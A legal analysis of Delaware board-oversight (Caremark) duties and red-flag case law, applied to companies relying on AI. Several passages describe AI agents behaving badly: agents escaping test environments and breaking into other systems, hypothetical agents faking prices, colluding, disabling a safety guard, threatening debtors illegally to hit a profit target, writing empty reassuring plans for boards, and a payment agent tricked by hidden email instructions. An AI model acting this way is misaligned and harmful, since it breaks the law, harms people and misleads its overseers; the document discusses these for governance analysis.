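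Boeing is a less clear example of mission-critical risk because it also sells military aircraft and could survive a bad year for passenger jets. But the safety of its aircraft was clearly a central concern, so a danger to life seems to count heavily even when the company would survive the disaster.

Regulation is good evidence that a risk is central, but it is not enough by itself. Every company must follow tax law, employment law and fire codes, and a board that monitored them all equally closely would have little time for anything else. A useful test for directors is whether one serious failure could kill people, stop the company from selling its main product or make it lose a licence it needs to operate, although no court has adopted the test in those words.

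The courts' wording is not quite settled. *Marchand* requires boards to try to monitor "central compliance risks", though it is better known for the phrase "mission critical". In a footnote to her Teligent ruling, McCormick warns against letting that phrase replace the rule. She cites the McDonald's litigation for the point that every mission-critical risk is probably a central compliance risk, but some central compliance risks may not be grave enough to count as mission-critical. A board that asks only what could destroy the company may therefore overlook some central compliance risks. For example, an insurer would probably survive a large fine for wrongly denying claims, but paying valid claims is still one of its central legal duties.

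Judges look at these risks only after something has gone wrong, when hindsight makes the risk that caused the disaster look central. Directors have to decide in advance which of many risks to focus on. The bad-faith requirement gives them some protection, because a board that sincerely thought about its main risks and left one out has made a mistake rather than acted in bad faith. Blue Bell's directors could hardly claim to have made that kind of mistake about food safety.

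### How much of a system is enough

Once directors have identified a central risk, the law leaves the design of the reporting system largely to them. The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Marchand* that they have "great discretion to design context- and industry-specific approaches" suited to the company's business and resources. A start-up with thirty employees can have a much simpler system than Boeing. Directors can give the work to a committee or keep it for the whole board. But the court's "bottom-line requirement" is that the board try to set up a reasonable system that reports to the board itself.

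McCormick reads this as requiring judges to look for some sign that the system works, not just that it exists. That is hard to reconcile with the word "utterly", and with the trial judge's view in *Marchand* that ineffective controls are not grounds for a shareholder to sue. The best way to reconcile them is probably to ask whether the system could bring bad news to the board. Controls can pass that test even if they miss a particular problem, but an arrangement that lets managers choose what to tell the board cannot, no matter how often they meet.

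In practice, a board can meet the minimum with little effort. It has to make someone responsible for each central risk, set dates for discussing it, and require managers to report on it, including when the news is bad. Most large companies will do this. These steps alone do not amount to good oversight, but a board that has taken them sincerely will be hard to accuse of an utter failure.

### Three ways AI can become mission-critical

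No Delaware court has called AI a mission-critical risk. But the reasoning in these cases applies whether a person or a machine does the work, and it suggests three situations in which a board would need reports about AI.

If a company's only product is an AI system that reads scans for signs of cancer, a dangerous flaw in that system is a mission-critical risk, as listeria was for the ice cream maker Blue Bell.

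AI may also run operations on which people's safety depends, even if customers never see it. For example, a company that makes solvents might let an AI system control the temperature and pressure in its reactors, where an error could blow up the plant.

Third, the company may rely on AI to comply with the law, by having it check transactions for crime or decide which incidents to report to a regulator. A failure is harder to notice in this case because the faulty system is the one meant to alert people to problems. AI that prepares the board's papers belongs in this group too. At Teligent, two executives had to discuss whether to leave out a slide about an inspection, and their emails became evidence. An AI system that summarises hundreds of documents for the board could omit the same inspection without anyone deciding to hide it.

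### Four companies

How much an AI system matters to a board can depend on what the company sells. If a furniture retailer uses AI to write its advertisements, the system might invent a discount or copy a rival's slogan, and the retailer might have to pay a fine or damages. But it can withdraw the advertisement and keep selling furniture, so its directors can almost certainly leave this to managers. If the company sold dietary supplements and the AI-written advertisements said they cured diabetes, the legality of its health claims might well be a central compliance risk.

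Money laundering was a central legal risk for banks long before they used AI to check for it, as AmSouth's penalties show. AI changes what directors need to know. A report that the system flagged 8,000 payments last quarter shows that it is active, but not how many suspicious payments it missed. A sensible board would ask for an estimate of that number. But if the board receives regular reports on money laundering and sincerely believes they are adequate, an information-systems claim will probably fail, even if the reports give only the number of flagged payments. AmSouth's directors won even though the bank's controls had serious faults.

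A company that runs driverless taxis is the clearest case of the four. Its only product is a ride in a car that AI drives. A mistake can kill a passenger or a pedestrian, and a regulator that loses confidence in the cars could take them all off the road. The company's directors should put safety on the agenda at fixed intervals and require managers to report serious crashes and near misses. If their board papers covered only the number of rides and the cost per mile, they would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors, who heard regularly about operations but not about food safety.

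Even at a driverless car company, the risk to monitor is unsafe driving, and the AI is only one possible cause. Worn brakes or a badly trained remote operator could also kill someone, and a board that monitored only the software would miss both.

### When AI agents do nearly everything

The fourth company is an online pharmacy with five human directors and hardly any other staff. AI agents choose its suppliers, set prices, check prescriptions, answer customers, file its tax returns and write the board's papers. The directors know they depend on AI for almost everything, so they are tempted to put a single "AI risk" item on the agenda and treat that as sufficient oversight.

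It would probably be a mistake for a board to oversee AI as a single category of risk. In *Marchand* and the cases that followed it, the courts asked about what the company had to get right, such as food safety, clinical trials, aircraft safety and drug manufacturing. They did not ask about "employees" as a category, although employees did the work. Suppose a pharmacy's AI agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and get 99.9% of them right. If the ten daily errors are all opioids sent out without a valid prescription, the company could lose its licence. An average across all tasks would hide the error rate for opioid prescriptions, which is the figure the directors most need. Teligent's board had a committee that oversaw financial reporting, but this did not help with FDA compliance. Similarly, having a committee that hears about AI in general might not answer a claim that the board failed to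 oversee prescriptions.

There is still a good argument for treating AI as a risk of its own. At Allis-Chalmers some departments fixed prices while others obeyed the law, because different people ran them. The pharmacy's agents may all run on the same underlying model, in which case a single faulty update could affect prescriptions, tax and customer service on the same night. It could also affect the reports on all three, so the directors might not learn of the failures. Separate reports on each legal duty would not protect the directors if the same model wrote every report. Where a law regulates AI systems directly, complying with it is a legal duty like any other.

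The pharmacy's directors should therefore start with their central legal duties, such as dispensing medicines lawfully, and find out which agents affect each one. They should then add AI to the list as a possible common cause of failure. If they have time for only one, it should be the legal duties, because a court would probably first ask what the board did to monitor compliance with the law the company broke.

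Directors also have to decide for themselves what information must reach them. Teligent's directors left that choice to managers, and McCormick allowed a claim against them on that basis. If the pharmacy's directors give no instructions, its agents will choose what to report, and a judge seems unlikely to view that more favorably.

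## Red flags: which warnings a board must act on

A board with a good reporting system receives many reports of problems. After a disaster, shareholders can obtain those reports and argue that each one was a warning the directors ignored. If judges always accepted that argument, directors would be safer from liability if they knew less. Delaware judges are therefore strict about which warnings count as red flags.

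### The tests

Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling on the door plug accident, gives the tests in a single sentence. Directors risk liability over a warning only if:

1. it reached them;
2. it clearly signalled that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm;
3. it was closely connected to the harm that followed; and
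4. they consciously ignored it.

Zurn writes that a red flag must show "a need to act so clear" that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. If directors ignore an unmistakable warning, a judge can infer that they understood it and chose to do nothing, whereas they may honestly have misjudged a vague one.

### Boeing: ninety-five pages of warnings

The settlement over the two 737 MAX crashes gave Boeing's board a new Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors. It required at least three directors to know about aviation, engineering or product safety, and it split the jobs of chief executive and chair. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including three times in the week after the door plug accident. The full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks.

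Shareholders could hardly claim that this board had no reporting system, so they brought a red-flag claim. Their ninety-five pages of allegations covered almost everything the directors had heard about manufacturing, including inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft and poor control of tools. Zurn quoted the defendants' reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and thought the shareholders' approach would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

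Many of the reports described ordinary difficulties of running a factory, such as a shortage of experienced workers, rather than violations of law. Some did mention legal problems, and the ruling addressed those as well.

Directors learned from the compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. Shareholders said these were about workers who removed parts from aircraft without recording it. That would have closely matched the accident, because workers had removed the door plug's four bolts without recording it. But the shareholders inferred the subject of the letters from a plea agreement that Boeing signed in 2024, after the accident. They did not allege that the directors had known what the letters were about, so Zurn held that nobody had shown the board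 this warning.

A careful director would have asked what the letters concerned. But failing to ask is only carelessness, unless she was deliberately avoiding the answer.

The directors knew much more about "stamping". Boeing's workers stamp a record to certify that they have finished a required step, and some were stamping incorrectly. For months, the safety committee's papers listed the problem as a moderate risk. The 2022 compliance report described mandatory training, simpler instructions and an analysis of the causes. According to the 2023 report, noncompliance had been "steady" since 2021 and the company's efforts had not yet led to meaningful improvement.

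Zurn did not consider even this a red flag. Management was paying close attention to the problem and trying one remedy after another, so in her view the reports "did not disclose a need for board action". This is the most debatable part of the ruling, because after three years without progress, a good board might well have concluded that management's approach was not working. But to show bad faith, shareholders would have needed facts suggesting that the directors knew the effort was hopeless or a sham and let it continue.

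Other reports failed the connection test. Directors heard that debris in aircraft exceeded Boeing's limit, that workers might have installed unapproved parts, and that some employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf had complained of retaliation. Any of these problems could be dangerous, but the shareholders did not allege that any had contributed to the accident.

Zurn concluded that the shareholders had at best described "yellow flags", so she dismissed the suit for failure to show demand futility. An FAA audit after the accident had alleged 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier. Although such an audit is evidence of what was happening in the factories, it isn't evidence of what the directors knew before the accident.

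### Walmart: a deadline the board expected to miss

Walmart runs more than 5,000 pharmacies. In February 2011 it settled with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces US controlled-drug laws, and promised to run a compliance system in its pharmacies until March 2015. Thousands of opioid lawsuits followed, and in November 2022 Walmart agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle most of them. Its shareholders sued the directors and officers, and a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, issued two rulings in April 2023 that are easy to confuse.

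The ruling of 12 April was about whether the shareholders had sued in time. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors*. Shareholders normally have three years to bring a claim like this. Laster treated a continuing failure of oversight as a new wrong each day, so a suit can be in time even if the failure began long before. He counted the three years back from May 2020, when the shareholders began seeking company records.

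This did not save the claims about the DEA settlement, which had expired in 2015. Those claims survived because, according to the complaint, the public knew nothing of the settlement until the news organisation ProPublica reported on it in March 2020, and Laster held that shareholders had been entitled to trust their directors until then. Both points could matter for AI, because a faulty system may run for years before anyone outside the company finds out. But the ruling did not decide whether the claims were strong enough to proceed.

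Laster (2023), in *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, took up that question on 26 April. He allowed the claims about the DEA settlement and the pharmacies to go ahead. The documents suggested that directors had received a series of increasingly specific warnings:

- In January 2012, a memo told two board committees that "[s]ignificant compliance issues remain unresolved" and implied that Walmart would not comply until 2017, two years after the settlement expired.
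- In March 2013, the audit committee heard that the company's tool for spotting suspicious drug activity had "major issues", and that a related project was in trouble because Walmart had not bought enough database capacity.
- In March 2014, the committee saw a photograph of scores of people queuing outside a pharmacy two hours before it opened, many of them with prescriptions for the opioid oxycodone. The photograph was already twenty months old.
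- In June 2014, an internal assessment found that Walmart had no system in place for monitoring suspicious orders. It marked the issue "Board informed".

Walmart had blacked out or withheld much of the record of what its directors said in response, citing legal privilege for some of it. At this stage of the case, Laster had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour, so he inferred that the directors had made no business decisions about the problem. He found it hard to believe that distinguished outside directors would ignore such warnings, and he suspected that the explanation was in the missing text. He disqualified six of the twelve directors from judging a demand, which was just enough to excuse the demand.

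The shareholders lost on a third group of claims, about Walmart's business of supplying opioids to its own pharmacies. When a pharmacy ordered more than a fixed limit, Walmart allegedly shipped the drugs up to the limit and passed the rest of the order to another distributor. Laster thought this looked like "a blatant violation" of the law, but he dismissed the claims, partly because the complaint did not show that any director knew about the practice. For much the same reason, the FAA letters did not support a claim against Boeing's directors.

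The Walmart pharmacy case differs from Boeing mainly in what the directors heard about the remedy. Boeing's managers reported that they were working on the stamping problem but had not yet solved it. Walmart's directors allegedly learned that the company would miss a legal deadline by two years and did nothing to speed things up. No court decided whether this was bad faith, because the case settled for $123 million and governance reforms, according to *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, a page by Labaton, one of the shareholders' law firms.

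### Walgreens: a warning the company heeded

The pharmacy chain Walgreens used software that would not dispense fewer than five insulin pens, the number in the manufacturer's box, even if a patient needed only two. Government health programmes overpaid as a result. In October 2016 the Justice Department demanded information from the company. The audit committee heard about the demand in January 2017, but did not learn exactly what Walgreens was accused of until October 2017. Walgreens changed the software in April 2018 and paid $209.2 million in 2019 to settle the case.

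In *Clem v. Skinner*, Will (2024) dismissed a suit against Walgreens's directors over the company's billing for insulin pens and the software involved. She held that a single investigation does not necessarily warn directors that the company is breaking the law, because an investigation is meant to find out whether it is. Walgreens had settled other billing cases, but none involved insulin pens or this software, and trouble in one part of a huge business need not alert directors to a different problem elsewhere. The company had also fixed the software within six months of the board learning what the allegations were, and claiming that directors acted too slowly or did too little is not enough to allege bad faith.

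Will's point about separate parts of a business may be weaker when the same AI model works in all of them. Suppose an insurer learns that its model misreads scanned letters from doctors and has been wrongly denying health claims. If the same model reads letters in disability claims, the directors have good reason to suspect the same fault there. A shareholder could argue that the problem with health claims was a red flag for disability claims, even though different departments handled them. No Delaware judge has ruled on an argument like this.

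The Walgreens case also shows that software can fail to give a warning when it should. The company's system was supposed to warn pharmacists when a patient was refilling a prescription too early. But pharmacists had been changing the number of days a box was meant to last so that insurers would accept the claim. Because the system calculated from the false number, the warning did not work properly, and a lack of warnings did not mean that refills were on schedule.

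### Do weak warnings add up?

In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank. In that case, McCormick held that several warnings could together amount to a red flag, even if none would have been enough alone. She also accepted a complaint from a disgruntled former executive as a red flag, and allowed a claim against directors who took a year and a half to end an unlawful practice.

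The two decisions are easier to reconcile on delay than on combining warnings. Regions Bank's directors allegedly waited so that the bank could plan how to replace the income it would lose by obeying the law. Nobody alleged that Boeing tolerated bad stamping while it looked for another source of income. But Zurn considered Boeing's problems by type and found a reason to reject each one, whereas McCormick was willing to combine warnings.

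In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues expect the Boeing ruling to matter well beyond that case, though their firm represented Boeing and its directors. Zurn had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court when she wrote the ruling, but she was sitting as a trial judge, so the ruling does not bind McCormick or the other Chancery judges. Which approach prevails could be very important for AI, because each sign that an AI system is failing tends to be weak on its own.

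### When a model decides what the board hears

In the cases above, a person such as a compliance officer, regulator or whistleblower usually noticed the problem, and the directors either heard about it or didn't. If a company relies on an AI model to detect problems, there may be no warning, and the directors cannot tell whether nothing is wrong or the model has missed a problem.

Suppose a bank's system flags 8,000 payments in one quarter as possible money laundering, and investigators confirm that 4,000 are suspicious. The next quarter the system flags 5,500, and investigators confirm 1,500. Criminals may have moved to another bank, or they may have changed their methods so that the system now misses 2,500 payments it would have caught before. The board would see the same figures in either case. Investigators cannot tell which happened by examining the flagged payments more closely, because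 any missed payments are among those the system did not flag.

Matera's article on oversight and AI calls signs that a monitoring system is itself failing "secondary red flags". Its examples are:

- falling alert rates, as at the bank;
- model drift, which means that a model becomes less accurate as the world changes from the data its builders trained it on; and
- a mismatch between what the system reports and what customers or regulators are complaining about.

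These are sensible things for a board to watch. It is much less clear that a court would treat them as red flags.

### Falling alert rates

Boeing employees can report safety concerns in confidence through a programme called Speak Up. In December 2023 directors heard that employees had filed fewer reports that year than the year before. This could have meant that there were fewer problems or that more employees were afraid to report them. Zurn mentions the fall only in a footnote, as an example of the updates the board was getting.

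A low rate of reporting counted for more in a case about AmerisourceBergen, one of the three big US drug wholesalers. The law required it to report suspicious opioid orders to the DEA, and shareholders alleged that it reported very few even as the opioid epidemic grew. In 2015 the board approved a new monitoring programme, which according to the later Walmart ruling cut suspicious orders roughly a hundredfold.

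In *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis*, Laster (2022) thought these allegations would support an inference that the directors knew the company was reporting far too little. He dismissed the suit only because a federal court in West Virginia had found, after a two-month trial, that the company had complied with the law. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit in December 2023, holding that he should not have relied on that finding (Reynolds, 2023, *Delaware high court gives investors another shot*).

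AmerisourceBergen's directors had approved the change that caused the fall, and they knew about subpoenas, congressional investigations and many lawsuits on the same subject. The bank's directors have only a low number with two plausible explanations, which is probably a yellow flag under the Boeing tests. It would become a red flag if they learned that engineers had made the system less sensitive to save money on investigators, and that the bank was therefore failing to report payments it was required to report.

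### Model drift

Reports of drift may never reach the directors, because engineers usually handle them. Even a director who sees that accuracy has fallen from 94% to 81% can't tell whether the company is breaking the law unless someone explains what the extra errors mean in practice.

Whether a monitoring failure is a red flag depends a lot on whether the law requires the monitoring. A bank must look for money laundering, so a serious failure of its monitoring system may itself be a violation, and a report of that failure is close to a direct warning. Walmart's faulty tool for spotting suspicious drug activity was in this category, and Laster used the report about it as evidence of what the directors knew. If a retailer chooses to have AI read staff messages for signs of bribery and the model drifts, the retailer has a weaker safeguard than it thought. But it has not necessarily broken any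 law, so a judge would probably treat a report of the drift as a yellow flag.

A low error rate may also help directors in court, even if it adds up to many violations. In the Walmart ruling, Laster discusses an earlier suit against the directors of UPS, which had allegedly made about 78,000 illegal cigarette shipments between 2010 and 2014. UPS was delivering more than 18 million packages a day, and the judge in that suit held that such a small proportion of illegal shipments did not by itself suggest bad faith. Directors of a company whose AI makes millions of decisions a day could make the same argument.

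### A mismatch with complaints

Conflict between an AI's reports and outside evidence is the most useful of Matera's signs, because the evidence doesn't come from the system itself. If an insurer's AI reports that 99% of its denials are correct while complaints about wrongful denials triple, the directors have good reason to doubt the AI. Several lawsuits or regulators' letters about the same practice would make the warning even clearer. Laster wrote that AmerisourceBergen's directors not only saw red flags but "were wrapped in them."

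Under the Boeing ruling, however, complaints are a red flag only if directors know what they are about. A board paper saying that "regulatory correspondence has increased" is unlikely to be a red flag, but one saying that eleven letters accuse the company of denying valid claims might well be. The vaguer paper therefore lowers the directors' risk of liability, even though it is worse for the company. An AI system that summarises the board's papers could easily produce the vague version.

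Directors would be unwise to rely on not having known about a warning. Boeing's shareholders alleged retaliation against particular whistleblowers, but Zurn set those allegations aside because the complaint did not show that the board knew of the cases. She added, however, that the shareholders had not accused the board of failing in bad faith to set up a system that would have brought them to the board's attention. A shareholder suing over an AI system should therefore plead an information-systems claim as well as a red-flag claim. Laster accepts that the two claims can go together, for example when warnings reach a board only by chance.

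Directors should respond to any secondary red flag by asking management to find out which explanation is right and to report back by a fixed date.

Someone also has to check whether the response to a warning is working. Boeing's directors were protected largely because management's reports described what it was doing about each problem. At a company run by AI agents, the agents could write a convincing plan for every problem they report and update it each quarter, whether or not anything improved. Boeing's managers at least told the board plainly that the stamping figures had not improved. Directors who know that nobody is checking whether the plans work would have a weaker defence.

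### A hard case: agents that left their test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg also reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both companies and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

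Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, so their directors owe the duty of oversight. But none of this shows that either company broke the law, let alone that its directors acted in bad faith. As Will pointed out in the Walgreens case, regulators investigate to find out whether a company broke the law. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the EU's rules exempt this kind of testing because it is research.

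A shareholder bringing a red-flag claim over these incidents would first have to allege that the directors were warned before the incidents happened. The warning would have to be specific, for example staff telling the board that agents were getting past the limits of their tests and that the existing safeguards could not stop them. A general statement that agents sometimes behave unpredictably would be a yellow flag at most.

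The shareholder would also have to show that the warning pointed to illegality or serious harm. A person who deliberately breaks into someone else's computer usually commits a crime. A company's responsibility is less clear when its AI agent breaks in during a test and nobody intended it.

The companies disclosed the incidents, which suggests that somebody took them seriously but does not show what the directors did. The complaint would need specific facts suggesting that the directors knew of the danger and chose to do nothing. It would also have to identify a loss to the company and show that at least half the board could not judge a demand impartially.

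Most of the facts that would decide these points are not public, including what either board heard about containment before the incidents, whether any directors were responsible for the subject, and what the boards decided afterwards. The companies' shareholders could ask to inspect board records, as Boeing's did.

It would be easier to bring a claim over a future incident. Laster called the first 737 MAX crash "a blazing red flag", and noted that Boeing's directors did not need an internal reporting system to hear about it. The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI likewise cannot claim to be unaware that agents have left a test environment. If a similar incident did serious damage next year, and the records showed that the board had not discussed the subject since the earlier one, a shareholder could easily show that the warning had reached the directors and was connected to the harm. If the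 board had instead ordered stronger safeguards and they had failed, the directors would probably be protected, as Walgreens' were.

Directors of companies that merely use AI agents have seen the same news. For most of them, it is probably evidence of a general risk, like Boeing's shortage of experienced workers. It is closer to a specific warning for a company that gives the same agents access to other people's systems, particularly if its staff have reported an agent accessing something it should not.

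## Business risk, legal risk and profit from breaking the law

Most warnings a board receives are about money, such as falling sales, a cheaper rival or a borrower who may not repay. Directors who misjudge these warnings can ruin a company without anyone breaking the law, and Delaware judges have so far refused to hold them liable for that under the duty of oversight. When an AI system does serious damage, a shareholder's lawyer will therefore want to know early whether the system broke a law or only lost money.

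### Citigroup: billions lost lawfully

By late 2007 the bank Citigroup allegedly had $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. In January 2008 it announced an $18.1 billion write-down and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion. Shareholders sued the directors for ignoring red flags, most of them public news, including rising foreclosures, the bankruptcies of other lenders and a column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble.

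William Chandler, then the head of the Court of Chancery, dismissed the oversight claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). He noted that Citigroup had a risk committee, which met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The warnings the shareholders cited showed that the housing market was getting worse, but not that anyone at the bank was doing anything wrong. One separate claim survived, alleging that the departing chief executive's retirement package wasted company money.

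Chandler thought judges were badly placed to review business risks. A gamble with a 2% chance of disaster may be sensible and still end in disaster, and a judge who knows the outcome will struggle to tell whether the directors judged badly or were unlucky. In a footnote, he asked why, if directors had a duty to foresee a crash, they should not also be liable for failing to profit from it.

Breaking the law is different from taking a business risk. Chandler wrote that directors must have systems that would alert them to fraud or crime inside the company, so that they can step in. A judge can enforce that duty without deciding how much risk the company should have taken.

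Chandler did not completely rule out a claim over business risk. *In re Citigroup* (2009), by Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm that had defended the case, says the decision both introduced a duty to oversee business performance and, in effect, ended it.

### SolarWinds: a vital risk that no law covered

SolarWinds makes software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer systems. Until November 2019, one of the company's passwords was "solarwinds123". In December 2020 it discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. Its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

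According to the shareholders who sued, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack. One board committee heard a briefing in February 2019, and a planned follow-up never took place. These allegations closely resemble those in Blue Bell. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Delaware Court of Chancery judge Sam Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity is "mission critical" for online service providers, but he dismissed the suit.

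Blue Bell had to obey food-safety laws, whereas SolarWinds' shareholders did not credibly allege that the company had broken any law. They pointed to guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was about what companies should disclose, and to a New York Stock Exchange guide, which was not binding, so neither required SolarWinds to protect its systems in a particular way. Glasscock reasoned that, without such a rule, how much to spend on keeping criminals out is a business decision.

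The board had also assigned cybersecurity to two working committees, and nobody had told the directors about the password. Glasscock thought that the lack of reports should have worried a prudent director, but that failing to ask for a report was only carelessness. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

Glasscock left open whether directors could ever be liable for failing to monitor business risk alone. No Delaware court had held directors liable on that basis. He could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which bad faith would be enough, but he did not describe one.

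At a company run by AI, the extreme case might be a board that lets an AI agent invest the entire cash reserve without limits and asks nobody to report on the results, while no director checks for a year how much money is left. This may not break any law, but it is hard to see how the directors could believe they were doing their job. A shareholder could reasonably argue that they acted in bad faith, though no such argument has yet succeeded.

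### An insurer, a scooter maker and a bad investment

Lori Will, the judge who dismissed the Walgreens suit, has applied the distinction in three more rulings since the SolarWinds case. *In re ProAssurance Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) was about a company that insures doctors and hospitals against malpractice claims. It had insured a large national healthcare business and set aside too little money to pay the claims, and shareholders said the directors had ignored warnings about this. Will treated choosing customers and setting reserves as an insurer's ordinary business, and the warnings did not show that the company was breaking the law.

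In *Segway Inc. v. Cai* (2023), the scooter maker Segway sued its former president, alleging that she had ignored problems with customers' accounts while unpaid bills mounted. Because the company itself was suing, the demand rule did not apply, but the claim still failed. Vice Chancellor Will held that the duty of oversight is not a remedy for everyday business problems, and that a claim against an officer requires bad faith, just as a claim against a director does.

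In the most recent of the three, B. Riley, a financial services company, put $216.5 million into a buyout of Franchise Group, which owned chains such as The Vitamin Shoppe. Its board approved the deal the day after a meeting of just over an hour. The directors allegedly saw forecasts from January at that meeting, although three days earlier Franchise Group had supplied new ones that showed a key measure of profit falling by nearly 30%. Months after the deal closed, Franchise Group's founder was implicated in a fraud at a different firm. Franchise Group went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

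Will (2026), in *Marchner v. Riley*, dismissed the suit because an oversight claim requires that directors consciously disregarded evidence of law-breaking "within the corporation", and this fraud took place elsewhere. The court considered the directors' reliance on old forecasts poor preparation at worst. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, adds that the court saw downgrades of Franchise Group's debt as signs of ordinary business risk. After the fraud became public, the directors also had outside lawyers investigate.

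Will's wording is narrower than the test in the latest Boeing ruling, where Zurn looked for reports of "ongoing violations of law or a risk of serious corporate trauma". A warning that a lawful AI product was about to kill someone might be a red flag under Zurn's test, but under Will's it would also have to show a violation. The difference may rarely matter, because a product that kills people will often have broken a safety law, but it could matter for new uses of AI that legislators have not yet regulated.

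### Which side of the line an AI failure falls on

Suppose a furniture retailer's AI model recommends borrowing $2 billion to buy a rival. The directors agree, sales collapse and the retailer goes bankrupt. This is business risk, and the shareholders will almost certainly recover nothing from the directors. An analyst's earlier warning to the board that the model's last three sales forecasts were too high would make little difference, because it would be a warning about a lawful decision.

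The same retailer's AI agents might invent "original" prices to make discounts look bigger, agree prices with a rival's agents, or turn off a safety guard in the warehouse to speed up packing. These acts could break consumer, antitrust and workplace safety law respectively. They may cost the company far less than the failed takeover. But unlike the takeover, they are likely to support an oversight claim, though only if the directors acted in bad faith.

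Pricing agents can also create risks that fall between business risk and legal risk. Two rivals' agents might each learn, without communicating, that prices stay high as long as neither cuts them. US antitrust law forbids agreements to fix prices, but generally not high prices that rivals reach independently. Customers would pay the same either way, but only an agreement would clearly put the directors on notice of a legal problem.

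Theft through an AI system can also be either a business risk or a legal risk. If a criminal hides instructions in an email and tricks a manufacturer's payment agent into sending him $30 million, the manufacturer is the victim, and under the reasoning in the SolarWinds case the strength of its defences was a business decision. If the criminal instead tricks a hospital's agent into releasing a million patients' records, the hospital is also a victim, but it may have violated the federal law that requires it to protect those records. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, similarly advises directors to oversee compliance wherever binding security rules apply. If an employee used the agent to steal, the board would need a way to hear about it, because Chandler's rule covers fraud inside the company.

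Buying AI from another company does not turn legal risk into business risk. If the vendor's founder faked its accounts, the *Marchner* ruling suggests that the customer's directors did not have to uncover the fraud. But if an insurer uses the vendor's system to deny claims unlawfully, the insurer itself is breaking the law.

### Massey: profit from breaking the law

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Two years earlier, the company had pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that killed two others. It had also paid $20 million to settle a government suit alleging 4,500 violations of its water-pollution permits.

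In 2005 Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, sent a memo telling the people in charge of its underground mines to ignore any request to do anything other than "run coal", such as building overcasts. Overcasts are part of a mine's ventilation and help keep miners safe. Days later he wrote again to say that he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety.

Shareholders of Massey Energy brought a derivative suit, then asked the court to block the company's sale to a rival because the sale would probably transfer their claims to the buyer. Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, refused to block the sale, but he had to consider how strong the claims were. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. A director cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law. Directors therefore cannot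 defend a plan to break the law by showing that profits would exceed the fines. If an AI model recommends such a plan and lists the expected fines as a cost, the business judgment rule will not protect directors who approve it.

Massey's independent directors argued that its rate of violations was close to the industry average, and that the number was rising because inspectors had become stricter. Strine compared this to a child telling his parents that all the other kids are getting caught shoplifting. A company that dislikes a law can lobby to change it, but its directors must meanwhile try in good faith to make the company obey it. A board whose AI agents break the law would therefore have a poor excuse if it argued that competitors' agents do so about as often.

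Strine thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but he found no one liable. At a trial, shareholders would have had to prove what each defendant knew, and independent directors usually have less to gain from law-breaking than managers do. He would not estimate the chances of proving the case against Blankenship, who had no obvious reason to risk destroying a valuable mine. The sale went through, and the court dismissed the remaining claims in 2017, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*.

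### Giving an AI agent a profit target

An employee told to raise profits by 20% already knows that some ways of doing it are illegal, and may be afraid of going to prison. An AI agent with the same target may try a wide range of methods and, unless its designers have built in legal limits that work, may choose an unlawful one because it is the most profitable. An instruction that covers only profit is a little like the "run coal" memo, because it leaves out the company's other obligations.

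A profit target is not by itself evidence of bad faith. Boeing's directors regularly heard about production targets as well as safety, and that was not disloyal. Knowing that AI agents sometimes misbehave is not enough to show that directors acted in bad faith either. As Zurn wrote in dismissing the Boeing suit, directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized."

Suppose a debt collection company tells its AI agent to recover 15% more money. In a test, the agent falsely tells some debtors that they will be arrested if they don't pay, a threat that federal law forbids. The company launches the agent anyway, and thousands of debtors receive the same threat.

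If nobody told the directors about the test, the main question would be whether they had tried to arrange reports on illegal debt collection, as Blue Bell's directors should have done for food safety.

If the directors knew about the threats and ordered a fix, they would probably be safe from liability even if the fix failed. But if they learned that the threats were the main reason recoveries had risen, and approved the launch unchanged, they would be knowingly seeking profit from illegal conduct, as Massey's managers allegedly did. This would be true even if they had not told the agent to threaten anyone and did not know which debtors it would threaten.

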